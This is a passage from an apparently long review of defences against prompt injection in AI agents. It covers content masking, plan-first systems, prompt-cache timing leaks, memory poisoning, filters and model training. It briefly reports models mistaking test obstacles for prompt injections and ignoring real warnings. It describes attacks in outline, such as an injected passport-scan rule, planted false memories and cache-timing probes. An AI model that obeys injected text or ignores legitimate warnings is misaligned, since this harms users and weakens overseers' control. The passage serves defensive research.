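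Nikolić and colleagues tested this on ten websites they had built, with ten tasks each. Half the tasks, such as sorting products by name, did not require any untrusted text. The other half, such as finding out how much the user had sent to a certain person on Tuesday, did require it. In both groups, three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. With masking, a task typically cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much, but around 15% of tasks became cheaper because the agent had less clutter to look at.

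These results are encouraging, but most of the questions had short answers that fit the permitted types. Nikolić and colleagues also tested the agent on 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Masking again preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but the agent could not answer questions such as which new feature a user had requested, because the answer is free text. When the researchers let the reader return text after the user had approved it, the agent recovered its full performance. This shifts part of the burden to the user, who has to read each answer carefully. Seip and colleagues warn that people who see many approval requests start to approve them without looking.

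The method also depends on knowing which parts of a page to hide. In the main tests, the researchers or the site's owner labelled these parts. Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 rules were enough for each of three large sites, and that a language model could write most of these rules from the page's structure, without seeing its text. Labelling parts of a page is easier than identifying the author of every sentence, but it assumes that the owner is honest and every label is correct.

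### Checking values before the planner uses them

Restricting answers to certain types cannot stop an attacker from supplying a false value of the right type. If the user wants to send a report to a colleague, a phishing email from a similar address can make the reader return the attacker's address, which is a valid email address. Seip and colleagues therefore hide the reader's answers from the planner until the system has checked them against a source the attacker cannot influence.

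Suppose a user wants to install the Python package that prints coloured text in a terminal, and a forum post recommends "termcolor". The planner first predicts the package name from its own knowledge, without reading the post. Ordinary code then compares the two names, and the agent continues only if they match. To check a colleague's address, the system can compare it with the user's contact book instead. An attacker can make the check fail, but cannot get a value of their own choice through it.

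The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed. The first figure in each cell is for the model Qwen3.8-27B and the second is for GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Tasks | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for computer use | Seip and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack, no need to read the injected text | 81.7% / 97.6% | 61.1% / 73.8% | 88.9% / 100% |
| Under attack, injected text mixed with what the task needs | 95.4% / 98.5% | 18.5% / 27.7% | 86.2% / 81.5% |
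| No attack, Nikolić and colleagues' websites | 90.9% / 91.9% | 9.1% / 19.2% | 50.5% / 49.5% |
| No attack, OSWorld | 58.3% / 58.3% | 8.3% / 8.3% | 30.6% / 38.9% |

No attack succeeded against either protected system, while up to 46.2% of the attacks in the second row succeeded against the unprotected agent. Seip and colleagues' system lost no usefulness when the agent could ignore the untrusted text, and fairly little when it could check the values it needed. It lost much more on the ordinary tasks in the last two rows, several of which required acting on information that no independent source could confirm. A typical example is buying a laptop with a certain feature when only the seller's description mentions that feature.

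The system lost usefulness on the same websites where Nikolić and colleagues had found almost no loss. Their planner may read a typed answer as soon as it arrives, which keeps the agent useful but allows false values. Protecting against false values therefore seems to reduce usefulness far more than protecting against injected instructions, although another part of Seip and colleagues' design also contributes to the loss.

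Seip and colleagues' system hides the whole screen and then uncovers the parts it can recognise as trusted. In a test on 115 web pages, it left no untrusted free text visible. However, it also hid 56.3% of the trusted elements when GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the rules and 76.9% when Qwen3.8-27B did, and an agent cannot use a button it cannot see. Nikolić and colleagues' automatic labelling hid only about 5% of the trusted elements, but it left 36.7% to 44.1% of the untrusted free text visible. It had missed far less untrusted content in Nikolić and colleagues' own test, partly because Seip and colleagues count anything that an outsider can influence as untrusted. The two groups also counted elements differently.

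Hiding so much also increases token use. On successful tasks, Seip and colleagues' system used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many after allowing for the prompt cache. About 73% of its uncached tokens were fixed instructions and tool descriptions for asking questions and checking values. Excluding these lowers the ratio to 2.1 without caching and 3.1 with it. Training a model to work this way could shorten the instructions, but the agent would still have no source for facts found only on untrusted pages.

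### Writing the program before visiting the site

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) returns to CaMeL's approach of planning everything in advance, but gives the planner a much better description of each website. The system, Baya, uses a hand-prepared list of operations, such as searching for products or posting a comment. The planner writes a Python program with these operations and tests it on made-up responses, without connecting to the site. A separate process then runs the program on the real site.

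If the program fails, the planner receives a restricted error message, such as a notice that a required field is missing, and can revise the program up to three times. The message must not contain anything users have written. Baya can therefore learn how a site works without reading its content, which removes some of the guesswork that makes CaMeL fragile.

Chow and colleagues divide web tasks into three classes. In the first, ordinary code can complete the task, such as adding the highest-rated headphones under $200 to a shopping cart. In the second, the program is fixed but a model has to interpret some text, for instance to summarise reviews. In the third, the agent has to find out from the text what to do, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in their boss's email. An earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, put 81% of the tasks in the first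 class, 19% in the second and none in the third.

Baya needed a reader even less often than this analysis suggests. In 616 of 627 runs, no language model received any content from the website while the program was running. Ordinary code searched, sorted and counted, and sometimes matched similar words. In the other 11 runs, a model without tools interpreted text, for example to classify reviews. An injected instruction could have changed that model's answer but not added an action.

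Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, averaged over three models. An ordinary agent with the same list of operations and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. The agent with the list is the fairer comparison, because part of Baya's advantage over the browser-only agent comes from having a better interface. That comparison shows that planning in advance need not make an agent less useful and can even help. With GPT-5.6-Luna, however, the ordinary agent did better than Baya on two shopping sites. A person can repeat an order there with one click, whereas Baya's program has to find the old order, create a cart, add the item and enter the delivery details.

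Baya used an average of 1.37 million tokens per task, compared with 0.67 million for the ordinary agent with the same interface. The average task cost $0.70 instead of $0.34 and took 327 seconds instead of 87. A host could lower these averages by reusing programs when users make similar requests. The figures exclude the work of preparing each site. The forum in the benchmark offered only 16 operations to outside programs, enough for a third of its tasks, so Chow and colleagues had to build the rest.

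Chow and colleagues also ran Untrusted Content Masking on GitLab, where it completed 75.3% of the tasks, compared with 92.9% for Baya and 64.9% for the browser agent with the same model. It cost an average of $4.01 per task, about 25 times the browser agent's average across the benchmark. Nikolić and colleagues had found an increase of at most 84%, but they compared medians. Chow and colleagues compared averages, which a few long failures can raise sharply, and they let the masked agent take up to 120 steps while the browser agent had to stop after 30. The lower figure is a better guide to the cost of a normal task, while the higher one shows how expensive a masked agent can be when it gets stuck.

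### Which tasks lose most

How much usefulness an agent loses depends mostly on what the planner would have done with the untrusted text. Tasks that don't need the text lose almost nothing, and hiding it may even help the agent stay on task. Tasks that need a date, a price or a choice from a known list lose little if the model can write a good plan, unless the host also requires independent confirmation of each value.

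Summaries need not lose much usefulness either. The planner can have the reader write the summary and the host show it to the user, without reading it itself. The agent becomes less useful when the user wants it to act on the summary. The loss is greatest for requests to follow a checklist, answer an email appropriately or deal with whatever is in the inbox, because the text determines which actions the agent should take.

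Most of the trip booking would still work. The reader can return the dates and the budget as typed values, and the host can match the hotel's name against the travel service's list. But the agent would miss any rule that appears only in the document, and it would have to ask the user before relying on a hotel recommendation it could not check.

It is unclear how often people make such requests. Chow and colleagues' third class is absent from WebArena, but this is weak evidence that such requests are rare, because benchmark designers need tasks with a clear goal and an answer they can check. Chow and colleagues also left out tasks with vague wording. People who use an assistant for their email probably give open-ended instructions much more often, since they use it partly to avoid reading and planning themselves.

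Stronger models should narrow the gap where planning is the difficulty, because they can write longer programs with fewer mistakes and anticipate more of what might go wrong. This fits the smaller losses that Peters-Gill and colleagues found with their two strongest models. The results from Seip and colleagues are more mixed. Moving from Qwen3.8-27B to GPT-5.6-Luna helped their system complete about three more of 36 tasks on OSWorld, but slightly lowered its score on two of the other three sets.

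A planning model cannot use a fact that it isn't allowed to read. A better model might predict that a travel checklist includes a visa form, but it could not predict that a colleague added a new step this morning. For such tasks, premise 3 fails even if computing becomes almost free, because the user has to do the work that isolation prevents the model from doing.

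## Separate model instances and prompt caches

When a host hides text from the planner, something else has to read it. The host can call the same model again, run another copy of the model on separate hardware, or use a different model. These options differ in cost and in what they protect against, although people describe all of them as "a separate model".

### Another call, another copy or another model

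A separate call is enough to give a source a fresh context. A model's answer depends on its weights (the numbers set during training), the text in the context and some randomness in the choice of words. Answering a request doesn't change the weights, and the model keeps nothing when the call ends, so the line about passport scans can affect a later call only if the host passes on something from the first. The overhead is the repeated instructions and extra planning already described.

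A second running copy of a model has the same weights as the first, so it is just as likely to obey an injected instruction. It mainly protects against leaks through shared hardware. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) mentions attacks that read hardware caches, and one that exploits how some models process several people's requests together.

Giving each source its own copy of the model takes a lot of memory. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama3-70B, an open model that takes up 131.5 GB, across two large graphics processors (GPUs). Ten sources with a copy each would need 20 of these GPUs, whereas each of Chrome's additional processes needed only a few tens of megabytes. Three copies of the smaller Llama2-7B, at 12.6 GB each, fit on a 40 GB GPU, but they leave only about 2 GB for the prompt cache and other working data, compared with 27.4 GB for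 a single copy. A copy reserved for one source would also be idle most of the time, while a shared copy can serve many people at once.

The main reason to use a different model for reading is its lower price. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a million new input tokens cost $8 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.10 with Claude Haiku 5.5, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. In the earlier example with ten sources, the reading would cost 56 cents with Fable and less than one cent with Haiku, even without a shared cache. A different model might also resist an instruction that fools the first one, but an attacker can test an instruction on several models. A small model probably makes more mistakes and may be easier to mislead, so it is best suited to reading text without access to tools.

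Each model also has its own prompt cache, so Anthropic warns that switching models during a session means processing the entire request again. This matters little for a reader that starts with a fresh context.

The best-documented side channel between users of the same model has a cheaper remedy than separate hardware.

### How a shared prompt cache leaks

As a model reads a prompt, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token, and uses them when processing later tokens. A prompt cache stores these keys and values. They depend on the token and on all the text before it, so a provider can reuse them only up to the first difference between two prompts.

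Reusing the cached work for the beginning of a prompt doesn't change the model's answer, so a shared cache does not normally carry an injected instruction from one context to another. An attacker would have to tamper with the cache itself, which researchers have done in some systems. Reuse does make the reply start sooner, so if customers share a cache, one customer can infer from an unusually fast reply that someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

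Pennas and colleagues give the example of a support assistant that puts the customer's name and account number before each question. A stranger who guessed the name correctly could notice a faster reply. Spectre also reveals data through cache timing, but it can read memory whose contents the attacker doesn't know, while an attacker timing a prompt cache can only test guesses.

Long, unpredictable texts are difficult to steal through a prompt cache, because one wrong token breaks the match and each test puts the guess into the cache, which spoils later tests of the same guess. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) could not recover other people's prompts from commercial services in practice. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists two attacks with reported success rates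 of at least 89%, using over 100 requests per token. Gu and colleagues note that one of these attacks ran without network delays and cleared the cache between measurements. An attacker could more realistically confirm a short, predictable detail, such as a name in a standard form.

### What the audits found

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They compared how quickly each provider answered new random prompts with how quickly it answered prompts whose first 95% matched one they had just sent from another account. If the accounts don't share a cache, the two sets of times should look alike. The researchers reported sharing only if a difference as large as the one they measured would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

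Researchers found caching at eight providers and sharing between customers at seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure. At those two companies, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The chat models tested from OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented. The test, which relied on reply times, could miss a cache. It did not detect DeepSeek's, although other data confirmed that DeepSeek's cache was not shared between users.

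The researchers reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between separate accounts. The 2024 audit had found sharing at Fireworks, so the company had probably changed its system since.

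The sharing returned when Fahey sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards all its users' requests to many providers under its own account. The cache hit rate between different OpenRouter users was 100% on Groq and 4.8% on OpenAI. Fahey didn't need to time responses to measure this, because both providers report how many tokens came from the cache. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider accounts through OpenRouter, because the providers kept accounts apart as promised.

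### Where providers separate caches now

The main providers still use the customer's organisation as the outer boundary, but some now offer finer ones.

| Service | Default boundary | Finer separation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation and processing region | Optional key for each user or customer |
| Anthropic's own service, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | Workspace, a subdivision of an organisation | More workspaces |
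| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Organisation | None listed by Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Organisation, according to Anthropic; project, according to Google Cloud | More projects, if Google's description is right |

OpenAI recommends the optional key partly to prevent "cache-hit probing", in which one user of an application sends guesses to find out what another has sent. If a developer leaves the key out, all the application's users share one cache. Anthropic allows 1,000 workspaces per organisation by default, which is enough to separate a company's departments but not the individual users of a popular assistant.

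Companies that run their own models can use a similar method in vLLM, a widely used program for serving them. vLLM accepts a "salt", an extra value added to the label on cached text, so only requests with the same salt can reuse that text. Sun and Xiao report that the vLLM project and Fireworks both give timing attacks as a reason for separating caches.

### What separate caches cost

Separating caches slows the model down only when prompts from different users begin alike. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching because long matches between users' prompts would be rare. Chu and colleagues found that the benefit kept depends on the data. In one collection of chats, 31.47% of the cached work was reusable within a user's own prompts and 9.45% between users. In another, the figures were 7.06% and 25.49%.

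The table shows how much longer users waited for the first token than when everyone shared one cache. With selective separation, the system puts text in separate caches only if it looks private.

| Test | Separate cache for each user | Selective separation |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | 2.3–8.9% | not reported |
| Chu and colleagues, Llama-2-70B | 8.3–38.9% | not reported |
| Chu and colleagues, Qwen3-235B, long chats | 50.41% | 11.74% |
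| Chu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, long chats | 118% | 34.28% |

The wait before an answer starts usually grows more for large models because they need more computation to process the same text again. In a test with single, unrelated requests, all the methods performed about equally. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that the wait increased by roughly 45% for a model with 14 billion parameters at moderate load. As load rose, the wait on smaller models grew to several times its original length, probably because repeated work made requests queue. The percentage increase in total response time would be smaller for long answers.

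Separate caches also reduce how much work a server can do. In Chu and colleagues' tests, a server using selective separation processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as one with a separate cache for each user. When every request began with the same system prompt of about 8,200 tokens, selective separation was slightly slower than a simpler method that shared only that prompt. The simpler method would suit many agent hosts, because their longest repeated text is often their own instructions.

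Pennas and colleagues varied how much users' prompts overlapped. Separate caches performed about as well as a shared one when users mostly repeated their own prompts, but saved nothing when all the repetition was between users. Their system, CacheSolidarity, lets users share cached text until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious. It achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches, but left about 4% of prompts containing private information unprotected. The selective method from Chu and colleagues left about 3% unprotected in the same comparison. Pennas and colleagues therefore recommend full separation where no leak is acceptable.

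### Why delaying the reply is not enough

A provider could instead keep one cache and delay fast replies so that they look like slow ones. Yan and Zhang built a system that starts delaying replies once someone has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive text. It processed up to 1.6 times as much work as a system with separate caches, because the server could handle other requests while it held back a reply.

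Sun and Xiao found a general problem with this approach. When the server skips work for one request, all the requests waiting behind it finish earlier. An attacker who sent some of those requests can detect the time saved, even if the provider disguises the first reply perfectly. On a test server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt almost always showed whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. To make the signal weak, random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the test. The attack also worked against CacheSolidarity. Sun and Xiao didn't test Yan and Zhang's system, but it also passes the saved time on to other requests.

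They also proved that, whatever delay a provider adds, any benefit a customer can notice from text that others have sent also reveals something about that text. The less a provider allows to leak, the smaller the benefit can be, and with no leakage only the provider can gain from sharing. The proof covers customers within ordinary rate limits. The experiments ran on the researchers' own servers, so they do not show how well the attack would work on a commercial service. Still, the result is a strong argument for separate caches, much as the failure of coarse clocks was for Site Isolation.

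### How close this is to Spectre

The providers' response is the closest parallel to what happened in browsers. Researchers demonstrated a timing attack, and at least five companies made changes without waiting for evidence that criminals had used it. The companies that stopped sharing caches between customers after the audit probably did so mainly because of the demonstration.

It does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had already separated the caches of their chat models by organisation. When OpenAI announced prompt caching, it said alongside its privacy commitments to business customers that organisations do not share caches. Those commitments may have been reason enough for the separation, though published research on timing attacks could also have influenced the design.

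The change was also much easier than Site Isolation. Pennas and colleagues gave each user a separate cache in vLLM by adding one identifying token to the start of each request. A commercial service needs more testing, but far less work than the five years spent on Chrome. Customers lost no features, since the model gives the same answers with or without the cache.

The measured delays can be much larger than the roughly 2% that Site Isolation added to page loading. But the laboratory tests separated individual users, while providers by default separate whole organisations or workspaces. An application's users can therefore still share its long system prompt, which probably saves much of the repeated work. The actual slowdown was likely well below the figures in the table. Like Google when it isolated sites instead of origins, the providers chose a coarse boundary that sacrificed little performance.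 OpenAI leaves it to developers to add any finer separation within an organisation.

### Separating sources within one agent

A boundary between customers does not separate the sources in the trip booking. Maya's email, the shared document and the travel service's offers all reach the model through the same account, so the provider cannot tell them apart and the host would have to label them. Sun and Xiao recommend this division of work in general, with whichever layer can identify the boundary supplying the key and the provider enforcing it.

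Giving each of an agent's sources its own cache would often cost more than it is worth. Anthropic now charges 2.5% of the normal input price for cached text on Fable 5.2. At that price, and before storage charges, separate caches would make the split contexts in the earlier example 53% more expensive. The benefit would be small, because someone who edits a shared document usually cannot send prompts through the user's agent or time its replies. A travel service might learn a little from how quickly the agent responds to it, but many other things affect that delay. Separating the users of one assistant is more worthwhile, since any of them can send guesses and measure the result.

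Separate caches would not stop the line about passport scans either, because the model processes the same text whether or not it comes from a cache. Providers could separate customers with little overhead because one customer's request never needs another customer's text. The trip assistant, however, has to combine its sources.

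## Separate memories for separate sources

A clean context protects a task only until the host adds something from memory. For example, if the trip assistant saves the shared document's false rule about passport scans, the rule can re-enter the context when the assistant plans the next trip.

### What the memory holds

Wu and colleagues gave IsolateGPT a long-term memory with three parts: a full record of past conversations, summaries that a model writes from that record, and a list of facts about people and things. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) note in *CIMemories* that many assistants now use a simpler method, putting saved memories in front of each new conversation as plain text. OpenAI explains in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that memories do not belong to a particular chat, so deleting a chat does not delete its memories.

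A memory shared between apps is useful, for example, when a calendar app needs the dates of a trip the user booked through a travel app. False statements can also spread between apps this way. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which content from untrusted web pages and documents entered an agent's memory unnoticed and influenced what it did later.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how much such false statements harm Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's company. The test used 120 questions about a user's past conversations. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer, for example that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The attacker knew the questions in advance, which made the attack easier.

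Aegis's filter had caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in another test, but it blocked none of the 360 false memories. The memories contained no instructions to detect, and a filter would need the user's actual number of playlists to identify 15 as wrong.

### A flight booking with a medical history

Private facts can also reach the wrong service without any attacker. Wu and colleagues showed this with two apps, one for doctor's appointments and one for flights, installed in both IsolateGPT and their version without isolation. Both apps asked for personal data without specifying which. The flight app's description also invited the model to share whatever it had already recorded.

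1. The user asked for a doctor's appointment and gave a name, date of birth, city and email address. The request mentioned recent heart surgery, hypertension and asthma, and asked for "the most advanced service".
2. In both systems, the health app made the appointment.
3. The user then asked for a flight from Irvine to Paris on 10 June, with no further details.
4. The unisolated system filled in the name and email address, chose first class, and listed heart surgery, hypertension and "severe asthma" under other information. It booked the flight.
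5. IsolateGPT asked for permission to share the personal data, and the user refused. The flight app received only the two cities and the date, and replied that it needed more information.

The first-class ticket probably came from the user's request for advanced medical service, and the user had never described the asthma as severe. Shared memory can therefore expose data and also mislead a model about what the user wants.

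Separate memories were not enough to keep the health details from the flight app. IsolateGPT's hub tried to give the app the same data from its central memory, and only the user's refusal stopped it. Wu and colleagues tell anyone repeating the experiment to refuse. A user who clicked "allow" out of habit would have exposed the medical history.

The refusal also held back the name and email address, so the user had to enter them again. Wu and colleagues accept this extra effort as a necessary trade-off. A dialog that let the user approve the name and email address but not the diagnoses would have avoided most of that effort.

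Separate memories make users enter the same information repeatedly and answer permission requests, and reducing one of these burdens tends to increase the other. IsolateGPT lets users give permission once, for a session, or permanently. Permanent permission removes most of the requests between two apps, along with most of the separation between them. The system still asks for permission before every irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

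Wu and colleagues did not measure either cost. Their finding that isolation preserved functionality doesn't help estimate them, because the task in two of the three benchmarks with apps was to type out a given string, which requires nothing from memory.

### How often shared memory leaks

The flight booking is a single staged case, but larger tests found similar leaks. Mireshghallah and colleagues, most of them at Meta, invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each. They gave models all the facts about a person and asked the models to write messages for tasks such as applying for a bank loan. Many facts that were necessary for one task were inappropriate to share in another.

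Across eight models, between 14.8% and 69.1% of the facts that a model should sometimes have withheld appeared at least once in the wrong message. This measure is strict because it counts a single slip in five attempts at any task. GPT-5 leaked 9.6% of these facts over 40 tasks with one attempt per task, and 25.1% with five. Telling models to protect privacy made them share either everything or nothing.

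These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models on requests where memories from an unrelated part of the user's life could affect the answer, and the median failure rate was 53%.

### Where a food allergy belongs

A host could separate memories by source, by task or project, or by labels the user assigns. Suppose an email from a clinic mentions the user's peanut allergy, and the user later asks the assistant to book a restaurant.

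If each source has its own memory, the allergy stays in the clinic's store and the restaurant booking can't use it. This failure could go unnoticed, because a restaurant will accept a booking that doesn't mention an allergy, whereas a flight app will ask for a missing name. The host could release a single value from a fixed list, such as "peanut allergy", as some planners do with untrusted text. But it would first have to determine that the clinic's store might contain something a restaurant needs to know.

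This boundary is the best of the three at containing the false passport rule, which would stay in the document's store. It is hard to maintain once a model starts writing summaries, because a single sentence about the user's travel habits may draw on five sources. Karunanidhi cites another researcher, Louck, who argues that attackers can exploit this. If the agent summarises a hostile text, the summary may count as the agent's own work and be trusted even though the original was not.

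If each project has its own memory, the agent can use Maya's email and the shared document together, as the trip requires. The false rule could still affect the rest of that trip, but not a later trip with its own project. The allergy would be stored in a health project, so the user would have to copy it into the restaurant project. A project boundary also can't stop leaks within a subject. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those it should not have received.

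Labels handle the allergy best, because the user can mark it for both health and food. But the user has to think of this in advance for every fact that might matter later, and few people are likely to.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes that the host label each memory, without the user's help, with a list of the people who were present when the agent learned it. The host puts a memory F into a conversation C only if V(C) ⊆ Aud(F), meaning that everyone who can see the conversation is on the memory's list. If the restaurant's staff joined the chat, the rule would hide the allergy from them, because they were not present for the exchange with the clinic. Liu accepts this overblocking because relaxing the rule would require a model to judge the content.

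When the user is alone with the assistant, the rule lets everything through, including the passport rule. It also does not control what the agent then sends to a restaurant. No forbidden fact got through in Liu's 79 invented scenarios, but this shows only that the software applied the rule correctly.

### How much separation could lose

Separating memories can lose at most the benefit of sharing them, and shared memory is far from perfect. In tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, models with access to every fact still included only 44–59% of the facts a task needed. The answers to Karunanidhi's questions were only in past conversations, so the 85.0% accuracy depended almost entirely on memory.

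Direct evidence on what separation does lose is thin. The closest test also comes from Karunanidhi. Aegis labels each memory with the channel it arrived through and retrieves the memories with the highest scores. Leaving out three smaller terms, the score is:

score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust)

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels. With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, an untrusted memory loses 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points. The false memories used the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32 compared with the true ones and added 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192 points. They therefore still ranked higher, and the labels made no detectable difference to accuracy. With weights of 0.45 and 0.35, the penalty rose to 0.245 points, the gain fell to 0.144, and accuracy under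 attack rose to 47.5%.

Karunanidhi next removed the attack and marked the memories containing the answers as untrusted, like the allergy in the clinic's email. With the higher trust weight, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. A memory containing the answer had to be 0.54 more similar to the question than a trusted competitor, and the model received none of the needed memories for any of the 120 questions. In 96.2% of its answers, the agent said it did not know.

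This is an extreme case, because every needed fact was in untrusted memory. In another version, the untrusted memories were mostly harmless and never needed, and the same weights raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. The loss in real use depends on how often people need facts that came from outside, which neither version measures. Karunanidhi suggests giving untrusted memories a limited share of the places in the context instead of penalizing them. That might let in the fact about the allergy, along with an occasional false statement, but it is untested.

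Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested a much weaker boundary on seven models. They sorted the memories under headings such as health and finance but left them all in the context. They compared this with a filter that included only memories similar to the request. The table shows averages on *PersistBench*.

| Memory in the context | Change in leaks between subjects | Failures to use a helpful memory |
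|---|---|---|
| Plain list | – | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | −5.7 points | 24.4% |
| Headings the model can add to | −8.8 points | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the request | −31.8 points | 71.3% |

Leaks averaged 56.2% with the plain list. Headings barely reduced usefulness but left most of the leaks, while the filter stopped more than half of them but made the memory nearly useless. The filter is crude because a memory can matter to a request without being close to it in meaning. A better choice of groups would probably lose less usefulness. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) supports this. Its system learned how to group memories and kept nearly as many of the needed facts as an ideal grouping, while grouping by similarity did much worse. But Hannoon and colleagues found that headings can fail when a memory belongs to several subjects, as the allergy does.

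Leaving a memory in the context also carries a risk that headings can't remove. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that an observer can sometimes infer from a model's text that a certain memory was in its context, even if the text never mentions it. The only way to prevent this is to keep the memory out of the context.

Training may reduce accidental leaks even without a boundary between memories. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model to judge which facts suit a task. On the benchmark from Mireshghallah and colleagues, its leaks stayed below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. If larger models improve as much, privacy will become a weaker reason to separate memories. False memories would remain a problem, because a model that leaks nothing can still treat them as true.

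Source labels seem more useful against planted instructions. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), adding the source to the score reduced successful injections on small models from about 80% to zero, but attackers who forged the source succeeded up to 30% of the time. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that systems are easier to fool when they judge trust from the text itself, because text with a confident tone gets a high score.

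Checking memories seems to add little overhead. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy. Together, the defences used 4.5% more tokens. The source check never blocked anything because the system treated every message as coming from the user, so the results don't measure the overhead of separating sources.

For memory, too, premise 3 depends more on usefulness than on computing. None of these studies gave each source its own memory store and then measured how well an assistant handled everyday requests.

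### Project-only memory in ChatGPT

OpenAI already lets users keep ChatGPT's memory separate for each project. According to its *Projects in ChatGPT*, chats in a project with project-only memory can draw on each other but not on saved memories or chats outside the project, and outside chats cannot draw on them. In *ChatGPT release notes*, Willison welcomed the option in August 2025 as the memory feature he had most wanted, because it gave users control over which old conversations ChatGPT considers.

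The setting is optional for private projects, and users have to choose it for each one. They cannot use ChatGPT Work in projects with this setting. With the default setting, chats on most plans can use conversations from both inside and outside the project.

OpenAI recommends project-only memory for keeping one area of work separate, and its training material mentions avoiding "context spillover" between clients. Neither reason concerns prompt injection, and the setting would do little to prevent it within a project, where text from uploaded files, Slack channels and Google Drive folders can still end up in the same chats. OpenAI also warns healthcare customers not to enter patient information when they use its improved memory, even with the project-only setting.

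OpenAI requires the boundary only when users share a project. A shared project cannot use any member's memories from outside the project, and this restriction remains even after the owner removes everyone else. As with prompt caches, the company enforces separation between people but leaves users to separate their own tasks.

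## Whether cheaper defences against prompt injection are enough

Splitting an agent's contexts or memories can make it less useful, so developers have good reason to try other defences first. Browser makers did the same after Spectre, until those defences proved inadequate. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether defences that don't split an agent's context will also fail. These include training the model to ignore injected instructions, filtering out suspicious text, and having the agent ask the user before it does anything risky.

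### Training the model

Wen and colleagues describe two ways to make the model itself more resistant to prompt injection. Developers can train it to follow only the instructions in the part of the context reserved for the user's request. The host can also put special markers around text from outside, so that the model can more easily tell where that text begins and ends.

Training the model to resist prompt injection is the least disruptive defence, because the agent can still read everything. If the user asks it to follow the team's travel checklist, a well-trained model could fill in the visa form and ignore the line about emailing a passport scan. A planner that never sees the checklist can't follow any of it. Training also adds no model calls, so the user doesn't wait longer.

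OpenAI has automated part of this work. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find successful attacks. The model learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the weaknesses this model finds to make new models more robust before releasing them widely.

Training can also make a model too suspicious. OpenAI tested whether two of its models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, respected warnings from the system they were running on. The Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (Bao, 2026) says OpenAI found that the models sometimes mistook obstacles in the test for prompt injections. Outside a test, a model that made this mistake might ignore a real warning.

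A robust model doesn't protect against flaws in the host either. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in how the framework connected a model's output to tools. These flaws allowed injected text to run unauthorised code.

### Filtering suspicious text

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that checks a document for instructions before the agent reads it. It can reject the document or delete only the suspicious part. One system, MELON, instead tests the agent's behaviour by running it again with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, the instructions probably came from the data rather than the user. This requires a second run, and it might also flag the travel checklist, even though the checklist is supposed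 to influence the agent's actions.

Filters can work with any model, and a host can add one without changing anything else. But Wen and colleagues point out that attackers can disguise their instructions, and that filters also remove harmless text. If a filter wrongly flags just 1% of harmless documents and a task requires ten, about 10% of tasks will have at least one false alarm.

Better filters can't fully prevent prompt injection, because the same words can be an attack in one task and a legitimate instruction in another. Siu and colleagues argue that telling the two apart requires knowing which input caused the agent's action, where that input came from and what the user wanted. They define ideal functions that would provide this information, but they don't claim that anyone can build perfect ones. A defence has to infer which input caused an action, because the model's computation doesn't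 record it.

A host that splits by source has an advantage here because it records where each piece of text came from before any model reads it. But it can't determine whether the user would want the agent to follow an instruction from that source.

### Asking the user

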